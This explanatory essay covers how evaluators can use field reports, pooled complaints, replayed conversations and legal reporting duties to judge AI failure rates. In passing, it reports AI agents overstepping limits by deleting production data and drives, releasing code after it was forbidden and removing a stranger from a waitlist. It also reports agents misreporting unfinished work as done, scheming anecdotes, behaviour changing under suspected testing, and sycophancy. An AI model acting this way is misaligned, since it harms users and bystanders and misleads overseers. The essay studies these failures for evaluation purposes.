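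The people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved. Recently, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user a place. The user did not know what the agent was doing, and the stranger may never have found out. The Observatory is probably right that it misses many incidents, but its count of 1,664 is not a minimum, because some of those incidents may be fakes or ordinary errors.

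### A warning from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often a suitable combination of signs would appear by chance.

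The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with none of the structure of a human sentence.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, aimed this warning at laboratory studies of scheming. One example is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 lied to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. In another study, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model may just have played badly. Laboratory researchers can also rely on anecdotes or mistake errors for plans.

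The posts on X avoid one weakness of those studies, because most of the users were trying to get work done, not inventing scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving. But the posts are more prone to selection bias. Suppose people ran 100 million agent sessions in five months, and one in 1,000 contained an ordinary error that looked deceptive. If users posted one in 100 of those transcripts, there would be 1,000 posts that looked like scheming, even if no model had schemed.

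Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the problem of intent with a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be a mistake or an attempt to cheat, and only a pattern of calls can distinguish them. An evaluator could look for a similar pattern in the agents that claim to have finished work they have not done. The evaluator would give an agent many tasks in which one step fails, and vary whether admitting the failure would prevent it from reaching its goal. If false claims of success are equally common in both conditions, carelessness is the better explanation. If they are much more common when admitting the failure would keep the agent from its goal, deception becomes more plausible.

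Summerfield and colleagues argue that even if scheming could be catastrophic, the stakes should not change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. They are right that the stakes don't affect how likely it is that a model is scheming. But an evaluator can still act at a lower probability when missing a real case would be very harmful, for example by running the test above after only a few credible posts.

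### Existence, rate and cause in the posts

The posts are good evidence that AI agents in ordinary use have deleted data, worked around restrictions and reported work they had not done. Some of the damage was serious. Claude Code wiped the systems behind a live service that held two and a half years of student submissions, and a Google coding agent erased a user's entire drive after being told to clear a cache.

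The posts give much weaker support to the claim that models already scheme in the strict sense. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think scheming does appear to occur in some of the incidents, usually on a small scale, but say it is difficult to establish in any given case. They found no catastrophic incidents. They accept that the agents in the more harmful incidents may have misunderstood their instructions or failed to foresee the consequences.

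People documented more incidents in early 2026 than in late 2025, but this does not show that an agent became more likely to misbehave in a given session. The posts do not support any estimate of how often agents fail.

For understanding causes, the posts are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed that coding assistants repeatedly released code after users had forbidden it, and suggest that training may have given them an implicit goal of writing code. They also found models that mistook real users for testers and changed their answers. Evaluators can study both. To test the first hypothesis, they could give agents 1,000 coding tasks with an instruction not to release anything, and 1,000 writing tasks with an instruction not to send anything. If agents broke the instruction equally often in both, they would probably have a general problem with following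 prohibitions rather than a specific drive to write code.

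## Estimating failure rates from reports and real conversations

The 698 incidents found in a count of scheming-related posts on X can't be turned into a failure rate, because only the companies know how many agent sessions people ran. To get a denominator, an evaluator can collect reports about a single system with a known user population and compare groups of users. An evaluator can also sample real conversations and count the failures in them, including those nobody reported.

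### Pooling reports about one system

Dai and colleagues warned that social media shows only the failures that spread there. Their alternative is aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use a particular system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences with it. An administrator pools the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns, having decided in advance which ones will lead to which action.

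In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI scribe, a program that writes up doctors' appointments. Staff and patients report errors to the hospital. If the errors cluster in visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital alerts the supplier and gives its maternity staff temporary rules for using the scribe. A doctor who corrected one wrong note could not have seen that pattern.

A developer acting as administrator can check its own logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside group can publish its findings but can't change the system, and it often depends on grants that run out.

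The best-known AI incident databases work differently. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. Dai and colleagues object that both mostly record news events, which can involve any AI system. One entry, for example, records the decision by New Orleans police to use banned facial recognition software, not how often the software misidentified someone. Researchers can count such entries by type and severity, but the counts have no denominator and depend on what journalists cover.

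Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that these databases often lack the details people need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that hold the logs.

Even detailed complaints about named companies achieve little if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns by pooling these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from the database as a whole.

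### Testing whether a group is over-represented

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that uses pooled reports to detect when a system harms one group of people more than others. The administrator of the reporting system needs to know what share of users belongs to each group, but not how many people the system has harmed.

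Suppose people over 75 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75, either because the chatbot harms them more often or because they are readier to report. To separate the two explanations, let P(R) be the probability that a user sends a report, P(Y) the probability that the system harms a user, and G the group. Bayes' rule gives

share of reports / share of users = P(R | G) / P(R)

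Dai and colleagues define the report-to-harm ratio as P(R)/P(Y) for all users and P(R | G)/P(Y | G) for the group. The reports include mistaken ones. The group's relative risk, P(Y | G)/P(Y), is then

relative risk = [P(R | G) / P(R)] × [average report-to-harm ratio / group's report-to-harm ratio]

The first bracket is the over-representation. Suppose it is at least β. If the group's report-to-harm ratio is at most b times the average, the second bracket is at least 1/b, and therefore

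relative risk ≥ β / b

Dai and colleagues give an example with β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, which means the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average. The relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so in the chatbot example, people over 75 would suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

That conclusion depends on b. Suppose the chatbot harms 1,000 of its 100,000 users, and users send 100 reports, or 0.1 per harm. The 20,000 users over 75 send 35 of these reports. If they send 0.125 reports per harm, 280 of them were harmed, or 1.4%, compared with 1% of all users. If they send 0.2 per harm, 175 were harmed, or about 0.9%, and the chatbot is slightly safer for them than for other people.

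Unlike simple counts, the test does not give false alarms from general publicity, because a news story that doubles reporting in every group changes neither β nor b. Publicity about one group can still cause a false alarm. The test also cannot detect a fault that affects everyone equally, as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users seemed to do.

#### From relative risk to a failure rate

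A relative risk shows who suffers more harm, but not how much harm there is. Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for the group's actual failure rate:

failure rate ≥ (β − f′) / (t′ − f′)

Here t′ is the rate at which group members report a failure they have experienced, and f′ is the rate at which they report one they have not experienced, each divided by the average reporting rate for all users. In the example, β is 1.5, t′ is 2 and f′ is 1, so the system fails at least 50% of the group.

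The estimate of 50% is so high only because t′ is so low. In the earlier example of 10 million uses, users reported 5% of failures and sent 15 reports in all, so someone who met the failure was about 33,000 times as likely to send a report as the average user. With t′ at 33,000 and the matching f′ of 0.67, the same over-representation implies a failure rate of about 1 in 40,000. An evaluator who knows nothing about reporting habits cannot choose between the two estimates.

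### Checking reports as they arrive

An administrator who repeats an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues instead use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level, such as 10%, no matter how often the administrator checks.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each new report will come from that group. The bet breaks even on average if the group's share of reports is β times its share of users, and loses money on average if its share of reports is smaller than that.

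Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the bet is fair if the group sends 20% of reports. One such bet multiplies the money by 1.8 if the report comes from the group and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the group sends 40% of the reports, the money grows by about 11% per report. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, the administrator flags a group when its $1 reaches $290, which takes about 56 reports. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, and 29 such chances add up to 10%. Testing 115 groups raises the target to $1,150, but because the money compounds, reaching it takes only about 14 more reports.

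#### The vaccine test

Dai and colleagues ran the betting test on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived in 2021. They defined 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it needed 80 reports to flag the men and 302 to flag the boys. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

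The researchers knew in hindsight which illness to look for. They also compared each group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people, not with how often the group normally develops myocarditis. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine, so this comparison could have flagged a harmless vaccine too. Analysts would still have to check the flag against the expected number of cases.

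#### The mortgage test

In a harder trial, Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had reported these refusals, so the researchers simulated reports under three assumptions about who would complain. They used 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives average results for the betting test with β set to 1.2.

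| Who reports | Reports needed | Relative risk of the flagged group | Highest report-to-harm ratio, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 1.4 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 2.3 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 2.7 |

The test found groups that really had suffered more refusals, but the formula had guaranteed much less. In the last row, β/b is 1.2/2.7, or 0.44, which would allow for a group that suffers less than half the average harm. The test did better than its guarantee because the disparities in these data were large, which an administrator with only the reports could not have known.

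A faster, approximate version of the test did badly in one case, where β was 1.6 and most of the applicants who reported had poor finances. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

Raising β protects against unusual reporting habits, but the test requires far more reports. When β was 1.8 and most reports came from financially healthy applicants, the betting test took more than 16,000 reports on average, and in one of 100 runs it flagged nobody within 40,000 reports.

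#### Choosing groups that reporters cannot see

The groups can be batches of a product or machines as well as kinds of people. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find a badly made one, and an AI developer could compare servers in the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic was sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Suppose those requests had produced 4% of the complaints, an over-representation of 5. Users could not tell which server had answered them, so their reporting habits would have been much the same on all servers. As long as the routing was unrelated to the kind of user, b would have been close to 1 and the relative risk at least about 5. An evaluator can therefore get much stronger evidence from the same complaints by choosing groups that are unrelated to people's willingness to complain.

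### Replaying real conversations

A developer that can read its users' conversations does not need to rely on reports to find a rate. OpenAI sampled conversations in this way when it measured sycophancy in GPT-5, but that required giving the model to real users first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates failure rates before a release. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

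1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each kind of misbehaviour with an AI grader and use its share of the answers as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

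When evaluators estimate a failure rate by replaying real conversations, the denominator is the number of conversations replayed. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. An AI detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was close to its rate for real ones.

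#### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They measured forecasting error as a ratio, so a forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 when the true rate is 6 is off by a factor of three, as is a forecast of 6 when the true rate is 2.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on the difficult prompts.

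However, for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation beat this simpler forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. It did better where rates really changed, with the more accurate forecast in 8 of those 11 categories. Developers most need a forecast when rates change, but they can't identify those categories in advance.

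The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A test that uses real conversations can therefore still be unrealistic if the model's tools differ from those in the product.

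OpenAI has tried to fix this for coding agents by having another model simulate the tools. The researchers gave that model the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, among other aids. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it made that mistake only 11.6% of the time. These sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, whose work may differ from that of customers.

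#### Failures that the sample leaves out

The main study excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and customers whose own software calls the model directly. A pharmacy whose chatbot calls the model directly would be outside the sample, and OpenAI's forecast would not cover the pharmacy's instructions, database or customers. The pharmacy's reports might be the developer's only evidence about them.

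The sample may also contain no examples of a rare failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where such failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance.

Field reports can show where failures are concentrated. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's overdose fault occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations. To estimate the rate to within about 50% either way, an evaluator needs to see about 15 failures, which takes about 1.5 million conversations. An evaluator who had read the pharmacist's report would know to start with conversations that mention a dose. If these make up 1% of all conversations and contain every failure, the rate among them is 1 in 1,000, and 15,000 of them are enough. Multiplying that rate by 1% gives the overall rate.

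The sample can in turn help the evaluator interpret reports. If it implies 100 failures a week and the developer has verified five reports from that week, users are reporting about 5% of failures. The evaluator can use that figure until publicity or a new reporting button changes how often users report failures.

### The test on public WildChat conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the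 rates in ChatGPT.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were within about a factor of three on average. In the similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. The WildChat results are impressive given that the conversations were two to three years old, but some errors were large. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11, so if the prediction is 10 failures per 100,000, the true rate could easily be 1 or 100. An outsider can use WildChat to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to check a developer's claim that an update halved a failure rate.

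Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as misrepresenting finished work and lying about tools, than for the other kinds. A few enormous misses probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11. The agent predictions were probably worse because WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of its conversations have no more than two messages from the user. Public data are therefore weakest for the kind of agent failures that dominated the posts on X.

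Evaluators can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four developers, and the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. But an OpenAI model judged the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, and nobody has checked the other companies' results against their private conversations.

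### What the law requires companies to report

Some reports will reach regulators because the law requires them. The table summarises the main duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The provider, then the importer or distributor and national authorities | Immediately |
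| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Usually 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

#### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider (the system's developer or supplier), then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when people follow the instructions,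 it must report the risk and stop using the system. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would let an evaluator check a report against them.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. A compliance guide, Applied Operations Protocols' *Deployer Obligations Apply*, gives a general deadline of 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement.

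As of December 2026, deployers do not yet have to follow Article 26. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the stand-alone fields. A pharmacy's website chatbot may not be high-risk unless it counts as a medical device.

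It is less clear whether the amendment postponed Article 73. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the amendment did not postpone took effect on 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. A deployer that builds a product on such a model has no duty under this article.

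#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, also puts its reporting duty on developers. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

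SB 53 does not require deployers to report critical safety incidents, but it gives the public a way to do so. The pharmacist could use it, although a chatbot's dosing error would not normally count as such an incident, even if it killed a customer.

### How the rules affect which reports arrive

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by their goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Each choice affects which failures an evaluator hears about.

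Their review of nine US industries found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from failures and holding companies responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes both goals. A deployer who reports an incident under Article 26 may reveal that its own staff ignored the instructions. One who reports a risk must stop using a product it has paid for, so some deployers will probably decide that what they saw was not a risk. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reduce this fear for general-purpose models by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

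Near misses may also go unreported. If the pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose before the customer takes it, there is no harm to make it a serious incident. The duty to report risks might still cover it, but only if the system is high-risk and the pharmacist concludes that it is dangerous, not that it made one odd mistake. Near misses can reveal the same faults as deaths and are usually more common. An evaluator who received only the compulsory reports would also have missed the decline in Claude's quality, which injured no one.

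Collecting reports from several kinds of people helps fill such gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the US Federal Aviation Administration learned of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other people had sent. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to take reports from pharmacists, customers and doctors, who see different parts of the same failure.

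Under Article 26 the provider receives reports first, so the developer's evaluators can check the logs and repeat the test quickly. Independent evaluators may not receive the reports at all. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A summary may show that an incident occurred, but an outsider cannot use it to reproduce the failure.

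When the EU's postponed duties begin in December 2027, the number of reports about high-risk systems will probably jump even if the systems fail no more often. Evaluators will need samples of real use from before and after that date to tell whether the failure rate has changed.

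## When field reports should change an evaluator's verdict

As these duties take effect, evaluators will receive more reports about systems that have already passed their tests. The nine cases show which kinds of claims tend to be confirmed when checked, but they do not reliably indicate how often non-expert reporters are right.

### What separates the reports that held up

The "event", "frequency" and "cause" columns show how far later evidence confirmed each part of a report.

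| Reporters | Their report | What the evaluation tested | Event | Frequency | Cause | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep farmers | Fences would harm hill sheep; Sellafield had contaminated the fells | Caesium in lowland clay soils | Yes | Not measured | Partly | The trial's results; isotope measurements |
| Beekeepers | Insecticides were killing colonies | Single doses for adult bees | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Experiments on whole colonies |
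| Drivers | Cars accelerated during braking | Throttles, cruise controls, brakes | Acceleration yes, braking rarely | No | Usually pedal error, sometimes a trapped or sticking pedal | Crash recorders, inspections |
| Vaccine recipients, doctors, parents | Clots, menstrual changes, autism | Trials too small for clots, with no routine menstrual data | Yes for clots and menstrual changes | Measured later | Yes, except for autism | Registers, antibody tests, app records |
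| Citizen-science volunteers | Species and galaxy shapes | Images that experts also classified | Usually | Varies by task | No claim | Repeat classification |
| ChatGPT users | Dangerous flattery | Mathematics, coding, malicious use, user approval | Yes | Not measured at the time | Mostly | Published conversations |
| Claude users | Falling quality | Average scores, often on a different build | Yes in 2025 and 2026 | Partly | No evidence of a secret downgrade | Reproducible examples |
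| Software developers | AI saved them time | The same developers' tasks with and without AI | No, in early 2025 | No | No | The randomised trial |
| Users posting about AI deception | Agents lied and disobeyed | Artificial scenarios | Disobedience yes, scheming unclear | No | No | Still open |

The developers were wrong about what had happened because they had not observed how long a task would take without AI, and most of the drivers were wrong because they had not observed which pedal was under their foot. In contrast, the farmers could see their sheep, and ChatGPT's users could read its answers.

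Most reporters could not see the cause, and many got it wrong. The Lexus customer who found a floor mat on the accelerator was an exception.

Reports were also reliable when they included a detail that would be very unlikely without a fault, such as a blood clot together with low platelets, or a Thai word in an English answer. They were reliable, too, when the evaluation had left out the conditions the reporter described. The METR trial, however, had tested exactly what the developers made claims about, so there was little reason to prefer their estimates to its measurements.

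The number of reporters mattered little. Five complaints led investigators to the floor mats, and six reports led to a vaccine being paused. Yet thousands of drivers were wrong about which pedal they had pressed.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

People remember and retell the stories in which outsiders corrected the experts. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* says that conflicts in which local knowledge proved better than expert accounts are "favored sites" for research. Collins and Evans were uneasy that the case studies in their field all recommended more public participation, and they looked for cases in which the public knew too little to contribute. A complaint that an engineer quickly checks, finds mistaken and closes is unlikely to become a case study.

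Reports that were investigated regardless of whether they became famous give a better base rate. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 state and federal investigations since 1990 prompted by people who thought their community had too much cancer. The investigations covered 567 suspected excesses of particular cancers or of cancer in general. They confirmed 72 of these (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure with varying certainty, and found one clear cause. The public mostly knows about such clusters from works like *A Civil Action* and *Erin Brockovich*.

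The 13% figure itself needs careful interpretation. US agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year about suspected disease clusters and settle most of them in the first conversation, so the 428 investigations had already been selected from a larger pool of reports. Some ordinary communities will also show a statistically significant excess by chance, while a small town with a real excess may not. Residents were usually right that their neighbours had cancer, but the investigations mostly failed to confirm an elevated rate or a cause.

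Even if few field reports reveal a real problem, evaluators should keep checking them, though the first check should require little effort. The CDC investigated 108 reported cancer clusters between 1961 and 1982 without finding a clear cause for any of them. But in the early 1980s, a separate investigation found a clear cause for a cluster of Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer.

Reports that experts have screened lead to action much more often. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals (2022)* followed 603 signals that the FDA had identified in reports about drugs between 2008 and 2019. Of the 413 that the agency had resolved by December 2021, 78% led to regulatory action, usually a change to the label. However, regulatory action does not confirm that a signal was real. The study found relevant published research for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and that research corroborated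 the FDA's decision for only 17 of them. The agency may have had unpublished evidence.

Regulators still depend on such reports. About two-thirds of the FDA's major drug-safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. The reports an AI developer receives are probably more like the unscreened worries about cancer than the FDA's list of signals, so the developer should expect a lower success rate.

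Collections of false alarms have selection problems too. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, contained only warnings that authorities had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation for the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and accepted four as false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and another third to be unresolved.

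Four out of 88 is not a false alarm rate either, because the definition of a false positive excludes any alarm that regulators never acted on. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, does not count. That may be reasonable in a study of regulation, but an evaluator needs to know how often reports are wrong, including the ones everybody sensibly ignored. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected that an earlier version of the count used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real.

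Evaluators cannot take a base rate for AI reports from any of these collections. A developer could estimate its own by logging every report, investigating a random sample as thoroughly as it investigates the alarming ones, and recording what share proved correct.

### A procedure for weighing reports

The following procedure is an original proposal based on the nine cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

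1. State the exact claim. Write down what failed, in which version and under what conditions, and whether the reporter is making an existence, rate or cause claim.
2. Ask whether the evaluation could have detected the failure. Estimate how likely a clean result would have been if the fault were present.
3. Count independent reports. Trace each report to its origin and group those that share one.
4. Judge the reporter's access to the event. Ask what this person could see, separately for each claim.
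5. Try to reproduce the failure on the deployed build, with the deployer's own instructions, data and tools. Check the logs first if they exist.
6. Update the odds, using likelihood ratios.
7. Choose an action: log the report, run a full retest, restrict the system or withdraw it.

Goodman and colleagues repeat an old criticism of cluster investigations, that investigators choose which population to study after they have seen the cases. An evaluator makes the same mistake by reading 500 complaints, noticing that 12 mention doses, and only then asking how likely 12 complaints about doses would be. With enough topics, some topic will nearly always look unusual. The evaluator should use those 12 complaints to state a claim, then test it against new evidence.

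The second step determines how much the original test results should still reassure the evaluator. If the evaluator believed there was a 10% chance of a fault, and the tests would have missed it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the tests could not have detected the fault at all, the chance is still 10%.

#### How much a repeated report is worth

Philosophers have debated the third step in the case of a novice who must choose between disagreeing experts. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea that the novice should simply side with the majority. Barnett suggests asking whether one could have predicted the agreement. If several people were certain to reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one of them believing it. An account that automatically reposts every complaint about a chatbot therefore adds no evidence beyond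 the complaints themselves.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that repeated opinions can have some value, and extends the point to rumours. Suppose a pharmacist reads another pharmacist's complaint that a chatbot recommended an overdose, asks the chatbot the same question and gets the same answer. The second pharmacist's report is new evidence, even though the first complaint prompted it. Someone who only passes on a complaint may also add a little evidence, if they would have kept quiet about one they found implausible. The evaluator should therefore ask what each person did before repeating the claim.

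Confidence is a bad way to choose between versions of a complaint. Collins and Evans observe that people outside a scientific dispute often become more certain about it than the scientists involved, because they learn of it from sources that simplify. Complaints probably become more certain in much the same way as people retell them. "It gave me a strange dose, I think" can become "it is poisoning people" by the fifth repost, so the evaluator should go back to the first account.

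#### What a failed reproduction shows

Like any other clean test, a failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weak evidence against it if the fault is too rare to appear in that many attempts. A log entry that shows the failure can be enough to prove that the failure can happen, so evaluators don't need to count reports to establish that.

Involving the people who complained also helps. Nisbet describes how hill farmers helped the teams measure caesium in their sheep and discussed the results with them. The farmers came to accept the surveys that released farms from restrictions, though they continued to distrust central government. A pharmacist who helps design the retest can tell the developer if the test questions are nothing like the ones customers ask.

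### A worked example

Suppose a clean evaluation leaves a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a chatbot has a serious fault. Twelve users then report the fault. Nine of the reports trace back to one post and add nothing to it, so the evaluator counts them as one, which leaves four independent reports. How much these should raise the odds depends on how much more likely each report is if the fault is real than if it isn't.

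| Reports counted | Likelihood ratio of each | Combined ratio | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 81% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 21% |
| 12 | 3 | 531,441 | 99.996% |
| 12 | 1.5 | 130 | 87% |

Counting the reposts turns a strong suspicion into a false near-certainty. It also makes twelve weak reports look more convincing than four good ones.

The second step of the procedure also affects this calculation. If the evaluation could not have detected the fault, the evaluator's estimate should have stayed at 10%, and four reports with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise it to 36%, not 21%.

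Multiplying the ratios has a less obvious flaw, which is that it ignores everyone who did not report. If a fault would normally produce many complaints, receiving only a few is evidence against it. When reports arrive independently and the evaluator can estimate how many to expect, the correction is

combined ratio = r^n × e^−(A − B)

where n is the number of independent reports, A is the number expected with the fault, B is the number expected without it, and r = A/B. In the earlier example of 15 reports, A was 15 and B was 10. Each report had a ratio of 1.5, and multiplying fifteen of those gives 438, but the correct combined ratio was only about 3.

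The same correction can change the verdict on the four good reports. If the evaluator expected three reports with the fault and one without it, the combined ratio falls from 81 to 11, and the chance of a fault falls from 81% to 37%. If the evaluator expected 0.3 and 0.1 reports instead, the chance falls only to 78%. Simply multiplying the ratios is therefore safe only when few reports would arrive whether or not the fault exists.

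### When to log, retest, restrict or withdraw

Doctors face a similar choice when they must treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the standard formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

In this formula, B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the chatbot, B is the harm the developer avoids by withdrawing a faulty system, and H is the harm of withdrawing a sound one. If leaving a fault in place does four times as much harm as a needless withdrawal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. When the probability of a fault is 20%, the two mistakes have the same expected harm, because 20% × 4 = 80% × 1.

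Both 81% and 21% are above the threshold, but 21% is so close that a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. The formula also assumes that no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making (1980)* covers the more common case where a doctor can order a test first. It derives two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test.

The same reasoning works for a retest. Let a needless withdrawal cost 1 unit, a fault left in place 4 units and a retest 0.2 units. The retest detects a real fault 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Comparing the expected costs gives

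lower threshold = (0.2 + 0.05) / (4 × 0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 7%

upper threshold = (1 − 0.05 − 0.2) / (4 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.05) ≈ 56%

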